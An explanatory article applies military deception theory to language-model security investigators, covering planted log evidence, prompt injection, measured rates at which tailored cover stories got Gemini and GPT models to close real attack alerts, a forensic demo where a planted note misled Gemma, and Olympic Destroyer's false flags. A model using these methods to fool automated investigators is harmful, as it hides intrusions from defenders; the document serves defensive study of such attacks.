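# Ambiguity-increasing and misleading deception against language-model security investigators

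## What are the two kinds of deception, and what is an automated investigator?

Companies and public bodies keep logs of what happens on their computers, such as who signed in, which program started, and which machine contacted which. Detection software scans the logs and raises an alert when something matches a suspicious pattern. Someone then has to find out whether the alert was caused by an intruder or by an employee doing something odd but harmless. Language models now do part of that work. An automated investigator is a language model, usually with search tools, that gathers evidence about a security alert or an intrusion and reaches a verdict.

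The intruder has an interest in that verdict and can write some of the evidence. Planted evidence is any log entry, file or other trace that an intruder makes or alters so that an investigator will read it as genuine. Military theorists have studied a similar contest, between a commander hiding an attack and the intelligence staff trying to foresee it, and they distinguish two kinds of deception. The deceiver can offer so many plausible explanations that the opponent cannot choose among them, or can build up a single false one until the opponent is sure of it. It is not obvious which kind an automated investigator resists better, because it can search widely and quickly but may settle on the first coherent explanation.

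### Confusing a target and misleading it

The distinction between ambiguity-increasing and misleading deception comes from Donald C. Daniel and Katherine L. Herbig, who taught national security affairs at the US Naval Postgraduate School. Their essay "Propositions on Military Deception" first appeared in *Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Military Deception* (Daniel, Herbig and colleagues, 1980), a report the school prepared for the Central Intelligence Agency, and then in their book *Strategic Military Deception* (1982). Some later pages swap their first names. For example, *Thinking Through Deception on the Electromagnetic Spectrum* (Posey and Zesinger, 2025) credits the idea to "Donald Herbig and Katherine Daniel".

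Daniel and Herbig define deception as the deliberate misrepresentation of reality to gain a competitive advantage. The deceiver wants to shape the target's beliefs in order to change its actions, and to benefit from that change. Daniel and Herbig measure success by this benefit, so a deception fails if the target believes the lie but acts as it would have anyway.

Ambiguity-increasing deception, also called A-type, makes several explanations look plausible at once. The false alternatives must be likely and dangerous enough that the target cannot safely ignore them. The target may wait for better information, which gives the deceiver time, or try to cover every possibility, which leaves it thinly spread where the attack comes.

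Misleading deception, or M-type, removes doubt by making one wrong alternative so attractive that the target concentrates its resources there and neglects everything else. Daniel and Herbig think that strategic deceivers usually aim for this because it gains them the most, but seldom achieve it in pure form because prudent commanders keep some resources back for other contingencies. Daniel and Herbig therefore treat outcomes as a continuum from utter confusion to confident error. When a target doesn't commit to the false story, an attempt to mislead often ends up only confusing it.

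The Allies used both kinds of deception before they landed in Normandy in June 1944. Under Plan Bodyguard, they staged invasion threats against Scandinavia, western and southern France, Italy and the eastern Mediterranean. Not every threat convinced the Germans, but Hitler and his generals had to consider many places besides the Channel coast. This helped keep troops in Norway and the Balkans that the Germans needed in France.

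The Allies had a narrower scheme for the Channel coast, Fortitude South, which pointed to one false site. They simulated troop concentrations in south-east England and arranged agents' reports, rumours and bombing raids to suggest that the main landing would be at the Pas de Calais, with Normandy as a preliminary. A sham invasion threat the year before had failed because German intelligence judged British resources too small for a real invasion. This time the Allies, who had 35 to 40 divisions available for a crossing, invented a force of twice that number. For six weeks after the Normandy landings, powerful German units stayed near Calais to repel an invasion the Allies did not intend to launch.

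Daniel and Herbig place even this famous case only about three-quarters of the way towards the confident-error end just before the landings, since German forces still covered the coast from Belgium to Cherbourg. They also warn against giving the deception too much credit. R. F. Hesketh, who worked on Fortitude, recalled Aesop's fly, which sat on the axle of a chariot and took credit for the dust. To know what the deception achieved, a historian would have to know what the Germans would have done without it. This difficulty largely disappears with a language model, because an experimenter can run the same case with and without the planted evidence and compare the verdicts.

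The distinction has since entered U.S. Army doctrine. *Army Support to Military Deception* (2019), a field manual for planners, calls the two types ambiguity-increasing and ambiguity-decreasing. Ambiguity-increasing deception gives the enemy several plausible courses of action to worry about, which is expected to delay or paralyze them or scatter their forces. Ambiguity-decreasing deception plays on what the enemy already believes and leaves the decision maker "especially certain and very wrong". The manual uses the Calais story to show the advantage of building on existing beliefs. The Allies knew from reconnaissance and intercepted messages that Hitler and his advisers already expected the landing at Calais, and it is generally easier to maintain a belief than to change one.

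According to the manual, ambiguity-increasing deception tends to succeed against indecisive commanders who avoid risk, and misleading deception against strong-minded commanders who accept it. Misleading an opponent takes more preparation because the deceiver needs detailed knowledge of how that opponent collects and weighs information. It is unclear how to apply the advice about temperament to a language model, which may not have one and has no service record from which to judge it.

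### From alert to verdict

Security teams turned to automation because they had more alerts than they could handle. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026) describes "alert fatigue" in security operations centres, the departments that monitor an organisation's systems, where the volume of alerts drives staff to quit and makes it more likely that a real incident goes unnoticed. Most alerts are harmless. Many come from a rule that worked as designed but flagged activity that looks suspicious in general and is normal in that office, which only someone who checks the local context can tell.

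Alert triage is the initial decision to dismiss an alert or escalate it to a human analyst. A needless escalation takes up an analyst's time. A wrong dismissal is more serious because the alert may never be reviewed again, which can leave an intruder undisturbed.

Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, built a test environment in which a language model has to do triage from scratch, starting with one alert and a searchable store of logs. Suppose the alert shows that a web server has rejected a malformed request. The model reads the record, which gives the time, the machine and the rule that fired, and then chooses a search. It can search for related alerts on the same machine, follow an internet address or a username through other records, count how often something happened, or look for sudden spikes and rare combinations. The results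 are added to the text the model is working from, and in most designs they shape the next search.

By this stage, the model is choosing between explanations. One bad request might come from a broken link, but hundreds from a single address within minutes look more like someone guessing the names of hidden directories, the most common attack in Tsegai and colleagues' sample. When the model has enough evidence or runs out of searches, it dismisses or escalates the alert and writes a justification.

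How long an investigation lasts depends on its investigation budget, the number of searches, tokens (the fragments of text a model processes) or minutes it may use on a case. Budgets can be small. Of the five designs that Tsegai and colleagues compared, the simplest could make three tool calls per alert, and the highest limit for a single investigation was ten. Another design ran three separate investigations of up to five calls each and took a majority vote. Their task also allowed only two answers, neither of which was abstention, a verdict that the evidence does not settle the question. A model in doubt can always pass the case to a human, however.

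Other systems search the logs before calling the model. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, simulated a large technology company whose systems produced 422,509 log events a day. Conventional software reduced these to 4,732 signals and then to 85 alerts, and only the alerts went to a language model. In the basic version, the model received the alert, up to 25 of the events behind it and some background on the people and machines involved. It returned a verdict, a confidence score and a list of the events it relied on. A verdict of "benign" with a confidence of 0.7 or more closed the alert. The model in this version could not search for records that contradicted the ones it was given, though Canale also tested a variant that could.

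Google already sells an automated investigator with its security software. It follows an investigation plan, runs and refines searches, decides whether the alert is a true or a false positive, and explains why, as Google Cloud's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent* describes. By June 2026 it had investigated more than 5 million alerts, according to TechInformed's *Google's SOC agent cuts alert review from 30 minutes to 60 seconds*. Google keeps human analysts in charge of critical, high-impact actions. But customers can also feed the verdict and its confidence score into later automated steps, as Google Cloud's *Agentic Automation* explains, so an investigator's error can affect those steps too.

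### What the intruder can write

A log line combines fixed text that the programmer wrote, such as the words recording a failed sign-in, with values the software fills in, such as the name a visitor typed and the address the visitor came from. *NLLog* (2026), a paper on a system for spotting unusual log entries, uses a threat model in which the attacker can choose values such as file names and internet addresses but cannot alter the fixed text or switch logging off. A field whose value the attacker chooses is an attacker-controlled field.

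Even an outsider without a password can write text into many log fields. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) lists the web address that a visitor requests, the identifier that a browser sends, the body of a request, the domain name that a machine looks up and the username in a failed sign-in. Getting text into these fields takes no extra work, because the request that carries the attack also carries the text, and the server records both. An intruder who is already inside can write to more fields, which in Canale's simulation included the location of the intruder's own program, the command that started it and the written justification for a privileged action. Someone with full control of a machine might also forge or delete whole records, a possibility that *NLLog* sets aside. Besides trying to look innocent, an intruder may plant a false flag, which is evidence that points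 to the wrong culprit.

Much of the research on such fields concerns prompt injection, which is planted text that works as an instruction to the model. It exploits the fact that a language model receives both its instructions and its evidence as text and can mistake one for the other. A false claim, by contrast, asserts something about the world without instructing the model. If the claim were true, the activity would be harmless or would need to be interpreted differently. A cover story is a planted false claim that gives hostile activity an innocent explanation.

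A model that perfectly followed the rule "nothing in a log is an instruction" would resist all prompt injection. The rule would not protect it from a cover story, because the model would correctly treat the story as data, and the data would be false. To catch the lie, the model would have to compare the story with another source, for example by checking whether the maintenance job appears in the company's own schedule. A human analyst would have to do the same. An analyst is unlikely to obey a command hidden in a browser identifier, but a plausible note about scheduled maintenance could fool a tired one.

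Canale's measurements support this. Fixed strings that resembled instructions had almost no effect. They led Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, a small Google model, to close one attack case, and the larger Gemini 4 to close none. Canale then had another language model write text suited to each case. On the first attempt, this text led flash-lite to close 22 per cent of the attacks, and Gemini 4 to close 17 per cent, excluding those the investigators had already closed without planted text. The successful text offered reasons, such as a team's approval for the use of a diagnostic tool, and contained no commands. It worked even though the investigators had orders to treat every field as untrusted data. The comparison is imperfect because the reasons were tailored to each case and the instructions were not. Gemini 4's 17 per cent also amounts to only about four cases. Still, it is hard to attribute the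 gap to tailoring alone.

Deception and instruction can overlap in practice. Pandey and Bhujang tested GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, with notes in which a supposed security administrator vouched for an entry and asked for a benign label. Each note combined a false claim with an instruction. With no precautions, the model labelled 68 per cent of the malicious entries benign. The figure fell to 15 per cent when the prompt marked all field contents as untrusted data. Attacks that bluntly ordered the model to ignore earlier instructions never worked. The military distinction between the two kinds of deception applies to the false claim but is of little use for the instruction, because both kinds work through the target's understanding of events, while an instruction tries to get the verdict without changing that understanding.

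### Two opposed expectations

The argument for thoroughness is that a single false story has to survive every check. Daniel and Herbig observe that a few contrary clues, if conspicuous enough, can call even a well-orchestrated set into question. Deception also generally gets harder as the target gains more channels for confirming the real situation, according to the U.S. Army manual. An investigator that runs twenty searches has more chances to find a record that doesn't fit the story than one that runs three. On this view, automated investigators should be good at resisting misleading deception.

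The same diligence could be a liability when the intruder offers many stories. Checking each plausible one takes separate searches, and if the stakes are high enough, a target has to consider even scenarios it suspects are false. Daniel and Herbig count that extra time as a gain for the deceiver. A model with a fixed budget might use it up ruling out decoys and finish without a conclusion. It might also escalate everything, which passes the confusion to human analysts who were already short of time.

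The opposite expectation assumes that the model favours a single coherent account. Daniel and Herbig write that as a target confirms more of a story, it tends to ignore, twist or explain away the details that do not fit, often the ones that would have exposed the lie. They cite one expert's estimate that a deception should be 80 to 90 per cent true. A cover story in a log can easily meet that standard, since the program, the account and the machine are all real and only the reason is invented. A model that favours coherence would be easily misled by such a story. Given five half-plausible explanations, however, the same model might pick the best and finish the investigation, where a more careful model would get stuck. Its choice could still be wrong, but the intruder would have had less influence over which error it made.

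One model could have both habits. It could search at length but use every search to support its first explanation, and its thoroughness would then give it little protection.

Searching more channels helps an investigator only when the deceiver does not control them. German intelligence could have worked much harder in 1944 without learning much more from England, because the British had turned the entire German spy network there and German air reconnaissance had declined. According to the Army manual, each additional channel the deceiver controls makes the false story more convincing. The intruders described in *NLLog* and by Pandey and Bhujang are in a much weaker position than the British were, because they control some of the variable fields in a log message but not its fixed wording or the rest of the logging system.

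## How do the two kinds differ inside a security investigation?

Partway through a case, an investigator usually has several explanations in mind and considers some more probable than others. For example, an alert might be triggered when files are copied in bulk from a company's storage at night, under an employee's account. An outsider may have stolen the employee's credentials, the employee may be stealing the files, or a faulty backup job may be copying the same files repeatedly. Ambiguity-increasing deception makes the probabilities the investigator assigns to these explanations more equal, while misleading deception raises the probability of one false explanation above the rest.

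### Measuring doubt and error

Entropy is the standard measure of how spread out such probabilities are. It is the sum, over all explanations, of each probability p times the base-2 logarithm of 1/p. The unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Entropy is zero when one explanation has all the probability. With three explanations, it is highest, at about 1.58 bits, when all three are equally probable. A-type deception raises entropy, while successful M-type deception lowers it.

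Entropy does not take the truth into account. An investigator that is 90 per cent sure of the right culprit has the same entropy as one that is 90 per cent sure of the wrong one, provided both divide the remaining 10 per cent in the same way. Formulas that include the truth come from research on deceptive planning, which studies how a robot or vehicle can hide its destination from an observer. *Deceptive Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (Savas, Verginis and Topcu, 2021) considers an agent travelling to one of several possible goals. The observer starts with a probability for each goal and expects the agent to take a fairly efficient route. As the agent moves, the observer uses Bayes's rule to multiply each goal's probability by the probability of the observed path if that goal were the destination, then rescales the results to add up to one.

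The agent gives every position on its route a cost and looks for the route with the lowest total. Savas and colleagues define one cost for each of two strategies. The first, exaggeration, means heading for a decoy:

exaggeration cost = 1 + P(true goal) − P(most probable false goal)

This is 2 when the observer is certain of the true goal and 0 when it is certain of a false one. The other strategy, ambiguity, means keeping all the goals about equally probable:

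ambiguity cost = the sum of |P(A) − P(B)| over every ordered pair of goals A and B

This quantity is 0 when all the goals are equally probable and grows as any one becomes more probable than the others. In both cases the agent must still reach its true goal with the highest probability it can. An intruder faces a similar constraint, since a deception that interferes with the theft is of little use.

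If "goal" is replaced with "explanation", exaggeration corresponds to misleading (M-type) deception and ambiguity to ambiguity-increasing (A-type) deception. The truth appears only in the exaggeration formula, so only someone who already knows the truth can calculate an exaggeration cost. An experimenter knows it, but an investigator in the middle of a case has only the probabilities it assigns to the explanations, and it cannot tell a successful misleading deception from a solved case.

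Savas and colleagues also vary how efficient the observer expects the agent to be. If the observer expects aimless wandering, it can infer nothing about the destination from the path, so the agent gives up on deception and takes the shortest route. Similarly, an investigator that treated everything an intruder can write as noise would be immune to planted evidence. But it would also ignore the web addresses the intruder requested and the commands they ran, which are often the best evidence of the attack.

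Later planners changed the formulas. *Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner* (Fang, Sadler and Blum, 2026) replaces probabilities with distances. Its ambiguity cost is the difference between the agent's distance to the false goal and its distance to the true one. Explanations of a security alert have no obvious distances between them, so the older, probability-based version is easier to apply here. The paper's treatment of time is more useful, because an intruder may need the investigator to hold a false belief only until the files are gone. The planner varies the strength of the deception along the route, which produces paths that run straight at the decoy and then swerve, as well as paths that drift away from it gradually.

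The observer in both of those models only watches. In *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions* (Suttle, Milzman and colleagues, 2025), the observer can also close roads or make them slower, and it picks the intervention it expects to hurt the agent most. The agent then prefers paths with a low value of information, which do little to improve the observer's choice. This is close to Daniel and Herbig's test of deception, which looks at what the target does. It also suits security work, where the three explanations call for different responses: resetting the password, suspending the employee, or sending the engineers a fault report.

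None of this shows which strategy works better. Savas and colleagues tested their paths on 560 people recruited online, but they tested only exaggeration, because earlier research on robot motion had found it more deceptive than ambiguity. In a setting with four possible goals, they asked people for a first and a second guess. Paths from two rival methods were much less deceptive when a correct second guess counted, because the true goal was often people's second guess. Paths from Savas and colleagues' own method stayed almost as deceptive. An investigator that reports its second-best explanation can therefore include the true one in some cases of misleading deception, but a better-planned deception can make the true explanation rank lower than second.

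### A worked example

Suppose an outsider with stolen credentials copied the files. The investigator initially assigns a probability of 0.70 to the outsider and 0.15 each to the insider and the faulty automation, which gives an entropy of 1.18 bits.

An intruder who wants to create ambiguity could plant some traces that fit the employee and others that fit a malfunctioning job. To bring each of the three explanations to a probability of one third, the planted evidence as a whole would have to be about 4.7 times as probable under each false explanation as under the true one (0.70 divided by 0.15). The entropy would then be at its maximum of 1.58 bits.

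An intruder who wants to mislead might plant a single log entry recording that a backup job is stuck in a loop. Suppose such an entry is 40 times as probable if the automation is faulty as under either of the other explanations. Multiplying the starting probabilities by 1, 1 and 40 gives 0.70, 0.15 and 6.00, and dividing by their total, 6.85, gives about 0.10, 0.02 and 0.88. The entropy falls to 0.62 bits, so the investigator is more certain than when it began, but it favors the wrong explanation.

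Whether this matters depends on what the investigator has to decide. The misleading entry raises the probability of the harmless explanation to 0.88, above Canale's threshold of 0.7 for closing an alert as benign, so the investigator would close this one. With the ambiguous evidence, the alert would stay open, because an even split still leaves a two-thirds chance that someone hostile copied the files. An analyst would have to spend time on the case but would at least see it. Ambiguity does more damage later, when the company has to choose among three responses. With the explanations evenly split, any choice has a two-thirds chance of being wrong.

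### Allowing for forgery

The factor of 40 assumes that nobody forges log entries. Suppose the entry appears with probability 0.4 when the automation is faulty and 0.01, by coincidence, when it is not, which gives the ratio of 40 to 1. If there is also a 0.1 chance that an intruder, whether outsider or insider, forges such an entry, its probability under each hostile explanation rises from 0.01 to about 0.11, and the ratio drops to less than 4.

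The same entry now leaves the probabilities at about 0.50 for the outsider, 0.11 for the insider and 0.39 for the faulty automation. The outsider, which is the true explanation, is again the most probable, though not by much. The entropy is 1.37 bits, higher than before the intruder planted anything, so the intruder's attempt to mislead has only increased the ambiguity.

| State of the evidence | Outsider (true) | Insider | Faulty automation | Entropy (bits) | Exaggeration cost | Ambiguity cost |
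|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any planted evidence | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 1.18 | 1.55 | 2.20 |
| Explanations evened out | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.58 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| False entry taken at face value | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.23 | 3.42 |
| False entry, forgery allowed for | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.39 | 1.37 | 1.11 | 1.57 |

The chance of forgery limits how much any single item can count. If there is a 0.1 chance that an intruder would forge a particular entry, that entry can never be more than ten times as probable under a fault as under an intrusion, however convincing it looks. In this example, the probability of the harmless explanation could then reach 0.64 at most, too low to close the alert. With a forgery chance of 0.01, the original entry would raise that probability to 0.78, and the alert would close. The investigator has to guess the forgery chance, and guessing too high also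 causes errors. Above about 0.4, the entry starts to count as evidence of an intruder, and the investigator would suspect every genuine fault report of being a cover story.

Planting more evidence can make the false story less believable. Suppose a real fault produces each of two such entries independently 40 per cent of the time. Taken at face value, the pair is 1,600 times as probable under a fault as under an intrusion. But an intruder who forges one entry can easily forge the other. If the 0.1 chance of forgery covers both, the pair is only about 1.6 times as probable under a fault, because a real fault would produce both entries only 16 per cent of the time. The probability of the harmless explanation then falls to 0.22, lower than with one entry. An investigator that multiplies the two ratios as if the entries were independent instead becomes almost certain of the false story.

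### Where the forensic categories fit

Digital forensics, the examination of seized or compromised devices for evidence, has its own terms for tampering. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues, 2026) sorts tampering into five techniques by what happens to a piece of evidence on its way to a reader. The reader may be a human examiner, a conventional program or a language model. Destruction removes the evidence before anyone examines it. Hiding keeps it from the reader. Obstruction lets the reader find it but not process all of it. Modification alters or fabricates content to steer the reader to a wrong conclusion. Injection makes the reader carry out an instruction.

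Obstruction is the closest of the five to ambiguity-increasing deception. The old way to obstruct an examination was to overload or crash a forensic tool. Giving a language model more evidence than it can take in at once has a similar effect, as does a program that cuts long files short without warning. An investigator that lost the records pointing to the outsider would drift back towards an even split.

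It would do so only if it noticed the loss, or if the remaining records were evenly balanced. When the lost part contains the only signs of an intruder, the rest may fit a faulty backup job, leading the investigator to a confident but wrong conclusion. Obstruction also supplies no false explanations, whereas Daniel and Herbig's A-type deception depends on them. An intruder who plants traces of three different culprits has obstructed nothing, since the investigator receives every trace intact. Under Breitinger and colleagues' definitions, fabricating evidence in this way counts as modification.

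Modification matches misleading deception better, because its stated purpose is to cause a wrong conclusion. It includes putting genuine evidence in a false context, such as leaving a real receipt where it will support a false alibi. But modification describes how the intruder treats a single piece of evidence, while the military distinction concerns the combined effect of all the evidence. A forged address can support a false story or add to the confusion, depending on what the intruder plants beside it. Breitinger and colleagues separately list attackers' objectives, which are closer to the military terms. Misattributing actors or events is usually an attempt to mislead, and disrupting the analysis is often an attempt to confuse.

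Their taxonomy shows that the effect of planted evidence depends on the reader. A human takes the sentence "this file has been verified irrelevant" as a claim to check, while a language model may take it as an order. Readers also differ in what they can see. In one demonstration, Breitinger and colleagues put two photographs of rhinoceroses on a disk image, along with a note that the animals were triceratopses and that the earlier label should be discarded. They asked Gemma 4 12B, a small Google model, whether the case contained any pictures classified as rhinos. The model answered no and cited the note.

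The model can interpret images, but the forensic software passed it every file as text, so it could not view the photographs. When Breitinger and colleagues gave it a tool for viewing images, it reported that the note contradicted the photographs. This was a single demonstration, the note mixed a false claim with an instruction, and the tool helped only one of the two models they tried. Still, the model's error had an ordinary cause, since it could not view evidence in the case file that would have exposed the story.

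Breitinger and colleagues count a model's error as a success for the attacker unless the model adds a warning specific enough to direct the examiner to the problem. Their reason is that people tend to check automated results less carefully than their own work. By that standard, an investigator that closes an alert as harmless "with some remaining uncertainty" has been misled, even if it assigned nearly equal probabilities to harmless and malicious.

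### The false flags in Olympic Destroyer

On 9 February 2018, shortly before the opening ceremony of the Pyeongchang Winter Olympics, a destructive program spread through networks connected with the games. It shut down display monitors and Wi-Fi and took the Olympic website offline, so visitors could not print their tickets. At one ski resort it stopped the lifts. Researchers named it Olympic Destroyer, and for weeks they disagreed about who had made it.

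*OlympicDestroyer is here to trick the industry*, published on Securelist by researchers at the Russian security company Kaspersky, recounts the confusion. Analysts at Cisco noticed techniques also used in NotPetya and BadRabbit, two destructive programs from the year before. On 12 February the Israeli company Intezer announced links to Chinese groups. Journalists pointed to Fancy Bear, a Russian group, because the security company CrowdStrike had seen it stealing credentials from sports organisations. A CrowdStrike executive, however, said that nothing connected the group to this attack. Another company, Recorded Future, found similarities to the tools of Lazarus, a group widely believed to be North Korean, but declined to name a culprit. Microsoft reported that the program used a particular exploit, then withdrew the claim a few days later.

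Kaspersky's discovery looked far more conclusive. Microsoft's development tools add a block of data called a Rich header to most Windows programs. The header lists the tools used to build the program and how many components each contributed, so it can sometimes identify a programmer's set-up. Using its software for comparing malicious programs, Kaspersky found that the header in the file-wiping part of Olympic Destroyer completely matched known Lazarus programs and matched no other file it knew of, harmless or malicious.

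The researchers then checked the header against the program itself, as Securelist explained in a second post. According to the header, the program was built with Visual Studio 6, an old Microsoft development kit. But the program referred to a Windows component that did not exist when that kit came out, and it contained start-up code that only the 2010 version produces. Someone had copied the header from a Lazarus program. The researchers also found another version of the wiper, apparently compiled more than an hour after the attack on the hotels began, with a header that looked genuine. They suspect the attackers were in a hurry and forgot to fake the header.

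In the worked example, the comparison software reported the face-value ratio, which reflected how rarely two honestly built programs share a header but not how often someone copies one. The chance of forgery was the number that mattered, because the author of a malicious program controls every byte of it. An automated investigator that stopped at the match would have blamed North Korea, but Kaspersky's researchers, who found the match on 13 February, held off from naming anyone because it seemed too good to be true.

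Whether the false flags misled or confused therefore depends on whose judgement is being considered. The forged header is misleading in form, since it imitates one group in precise detail. It could have led to a wrong attribution if nobody had checked the comparison software's result. The security industry as a whole ended up with several suspects and no agreement, and according to Kaspersky, no company publicly blamed North Korea based on the header. Cisco's security research group, Talos, concluded that the technical evidence was contradictory and did not allow a clear attribution. It thought the attackers had planted evidence both to frustrate analysts and to lead them to the wrong culprit, which covers both kinds of deception.

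The attackers' aims are harder to establish. Kaspersky's researchers suggested that the attackers may have been practising. The wiper did not delete its own components, so the attackers apparently wanted analysts to find it, and they could learn from the published reactions how to make a better false flag. The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, suggests that such operations in general may aim to confuse the public rather than intelligence services, which can look beyond the technical traces, because public doubt about attribution makes it harder for a government to respond. The Japan Times' *Olympics hack highlights emerging false flags threat* (2018) quotes one of the Kaspersky researchers, Vitaly Kamluk, as saying "Attribution is not just difficult, it's getting impossible".

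Dark Reading's *Olympic Destroyer's 'False Flag' Changes the Game* reports that US intelligence officials told the *Washington Post* that Russia's military intelligence agency, the GRU, had carried out the attack while posing as North Koreans, partly by using North Korean internet addresses. If the officials were right, the false flags drew suspicion away from Russia without fixing it on anyone else. That result is well towards the confused end of Daniel and Herbig's continuum, whatever the attackers had hoped for.

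### Sources the intruder does not control

Cisco Talos qualified its conclusion with the words "absent contributions from traditional intelligence capacities". The companies were studying a program that the attackers had written, while the intelligence agencies presumably had other sources. The Army manual's point that more channels make deception harder is called Jones's dilemma, after R. V. Jones, who worked in British scientific intelligence during the Second World War. Cross, Raymond and Conti (2015), in *Deception for the Cyber Defender*, apply it to computer networks and stress that deceivers have to consider the sources they can't influence and how likely the target is to use them.

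To count those sources, an investigator has to know who writes each field in a record. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (Manivannan and Alharthi, 2026) makes this distinction for cloud storage, in a system where a language model investigates anyone who accesses a decoy file store. The intruder controls fields such as the names of stored files, the parameters of each request and the text the intruder's software uses to identify itself. The cloud provider determines which identity and credential made the request, which network address it came from and which resource it reached. The system groups records into sessions using only the fields the provider derives, so an intruder cannot change the grouping by inventing text.

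A field that the intruder cannot control can be accurate and still not help an investigator decide between explanations. If an outsider steals an employee's credentials and uses them to copy files, the provider will correctly record that those credentials copied the files. It would record the same thing if the employee had copied them, so the entry is equally probable under both explanations and is not evidence for either. A network address has a similar weakness, because the provider records the last stop on a route that the intruder chose. Kaspersky's researchers traced the management of one Olympic Destroyer server to an address in Norway that turned out to belong to NordVPN, a service that hides its customers' real addresses. Investigators need a source that the intruder cannot write to and whose contents would differ depending on which explanation is true.

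Such sources are the main difficulty for a misleading deception, because the false story has to agree with each one the investigator consults. If every check had an independent one-in-five chance of exposing the story, the story would survive three checks about half the time and ten checks about one time in nine. Repeated searches of the same intruder-written field count as a single check. The makers of Olympic Destroyer copied a Lazarus header and used file-wiping code similar to the group's, but they still left contradictions. Lazarus protected its programs with passwords of 30 or more characters that it never stored in the program, whereas Olympic Destroyer's password was "123" and was stored in the program.

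Attackers need less work to make a case ambiguous than to make it misleading. Cross and colleagues give an example in which malicious software contains false addresses for the servers that control it. Analysts may blame a known hacking campaign if all the addresses belong to it, whereas addresses from many campaigns leave them with many suspects and don't have to be consistent with each other. Some ambiguity takes no extra work. Olympic Destroyer cleared logs and deleted backups in much the same way as NotPetya, but security blogs had published the commands, so anyone could have used them. Ordinary activity on a busy network also adds ambiguity. Manivannan and Alharthi expect an investigator with unlimited access to a cloud account's history to keep retrieving records until it has no room for more, and nearly all of those records will show harmless activity.

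Cross and colleagues nevertheless consider misdirection usually the more effective of the two, because the target is less likely to realise it is being deceived. They draw this from military practice and do not measure it. Misdirection also takes time. Savas and colleagues planned a route through Manhattan for an agent that needed an 80 per cent chance of arriving on time. With a 30-minute limit, the agent had no time for deception and took the shortest path. With 40 minutes, it went towards the decoy first. An intruder who acts out a false story by running real programs at plausible times also needs extra time, and leaves more records behind. Typing a false reason into a text field takes almost no extra time, and Canale's results showed that cover stories of this kind have worked on some models.

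Automated investigators may also make misleading deception easier to plan. The Allies needed intercepted messages to learn what German commanders believed. A commercial forensic product gives every customer the same prompts and workflow, as Breitinger and colleagues point out, so an attacker can buy a copy and study it before committing a crime. The attacker can test a false story on that copy and revise it until it works, though the results carry over only if the victim uses a similar version of the same product.

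### What remains when a false story fails

When two sources disagree, an investigator has to decide why. Cross and colleagues ask defenders whether they assume that a sensor is broken or that someone is deceiving them. An investigator that blames the sensor goes on believing the false story. Even one that takes the contradiction seriously may not return to what it believed before the deception.

The investigator that took the planted entry at face value now gives faulty automation a probability of 0.88. Suppose the company keeps its schedule of backup jobs on a server that the intruder has not reached. If a real job had gone wrong, the schedule would list it 95 per cent of the time, since jobs are occasionally left off. If not, a matching job would appear there by chance 2 per cent of the time. The investigator finds no such job, and its probabilities move to about 0.61 for the outsider,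 0.13 for the insider and 0.26 for faulty automation, with an entropy of 1.33 bits. Faulty automation is no longer the most likely explanation, but the investigator is still less sure of the truth than it was before it saw the planted entry, because it still counts the entry as honest evidence of a fault and weighs the missing job against it.

An investigator that had allowed for forgery from the start would give the outsider a probability of about 0.80 after the same check, more than the original 0.70. If the check proves that someone forged the entry, the harmless explanation is almost ruled out, because a faulty backup job does not forge log entries. The probabilities are then about 0.82 for the outsider and 0.18 for the insider. In alert triage, exposing a cover story is therefore enough to show that the alert is not harmless.

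Investigators learn much less from exposing a false flag, because everyone already knew there was an attack. Proving that the Lazarus header was forged showed that someone wanted North Korea blamed, but many attackers might have wanted that. Kaspersky's researchers considered whether Lazarus had forged its own fingerprint, expecting analysts to expose the forgery and rule the group out. They thought this unlikely because Lazarus had no evident motive and could not have known how skilled the analysts would be.

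The exposed forgery also cast doubt on clues that might have been genuine. The attackers had used NordVPN and a hosting company called MonoVM, both of which Sofacy (also known as Fancy Bear) had used before. That could have counted as evidence against Russia. But Lazarus had planted false Russian clues in earlier attacks on banks, and Kaspersky's researchers could not tell whether Sofacy was now framing Lazarus in return or someone else was trying to frame Sofacy.

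## How easily is a model led to one false conclusion?

Automated investigators often wrongly settle on an innocent explanation even when an intruder has planted no evidence, so an experimenter has to measure that error rate before attributing mistakes to planted evidence.

### Errors without a cover story

Canale measured this over two simulated days. After a warm-up period, the detection software raised 114 alerts covering 39 attacks. A language model read each alert and could close it as benign. Gemini 3.1 flash-lite left 17 of the 39 attacks (44 per cent) with no open alert, and Gemini 4 left 12 (31 per cent), so these attacks were missing from the analysts' queue. Some fields in these logs contained stray text resembling instructions, but none contained a cover story.

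The error rate is higher when counted by alert. Of the 59 alerts that showed the model part of an attack, flash-lite closed 31 and Gemini 4 closed 21. One attack can set off several alerts, and analysts miss the attack only if the model closes them all. But the models also cut false alarms from about 33 a day to about 3.

Every event the models cited was in the file. On real attacks, 56 per cent of the events that flash-lite cited and 68 per cent of those that Gemini 4 cited belonged to the attack. The models mostly cited the right records but interpreted them as ordinary work. This mistake is understandable in this company, where engineers use emergency access during outages, backups run at night and new products cause bursts of unusual activity. The prompt also told the models that such activity is common.

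Training can change how often a model closes alerts. Qwen3-4B is small enough for a company to run on its own machines. Before Canale trained it on security cases, it closed 84 per cent of attack alerts and 99 per cent of false alarms as harmless. One pass through labelled examples reduced the share of attack alerts it closed to 27 per cent.

Canale then added reinforcement learning, in which a model earns points for its answers. Closing a false alarm earned 1 point, and closing an attack lost 1. Sending an alert to a human earned half a point if the alert was an attack and nothing otherwise. If p is the probability of an attack, closing the alert earns 1 − 2p points on average and sending it to a human earns 0.5p. Closing therefore earns more whenever p is below 0.4. A model that learned this rule would close an alert that had a one-in-three chance of being an attack.

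When the training covered every type of attack, reinforcement learning reduced the share of attack alerts the model closed from 27 to 16 per cent. When Canale left some types out of the training, the share closed for those types rose from 36 per cent to between 43 and 86 per cent over six runs. The points scheme may explain the rise, but Canale could not confirm this. Making the penalty for closing an attack five times as large reduced the errors in one run but not in another.

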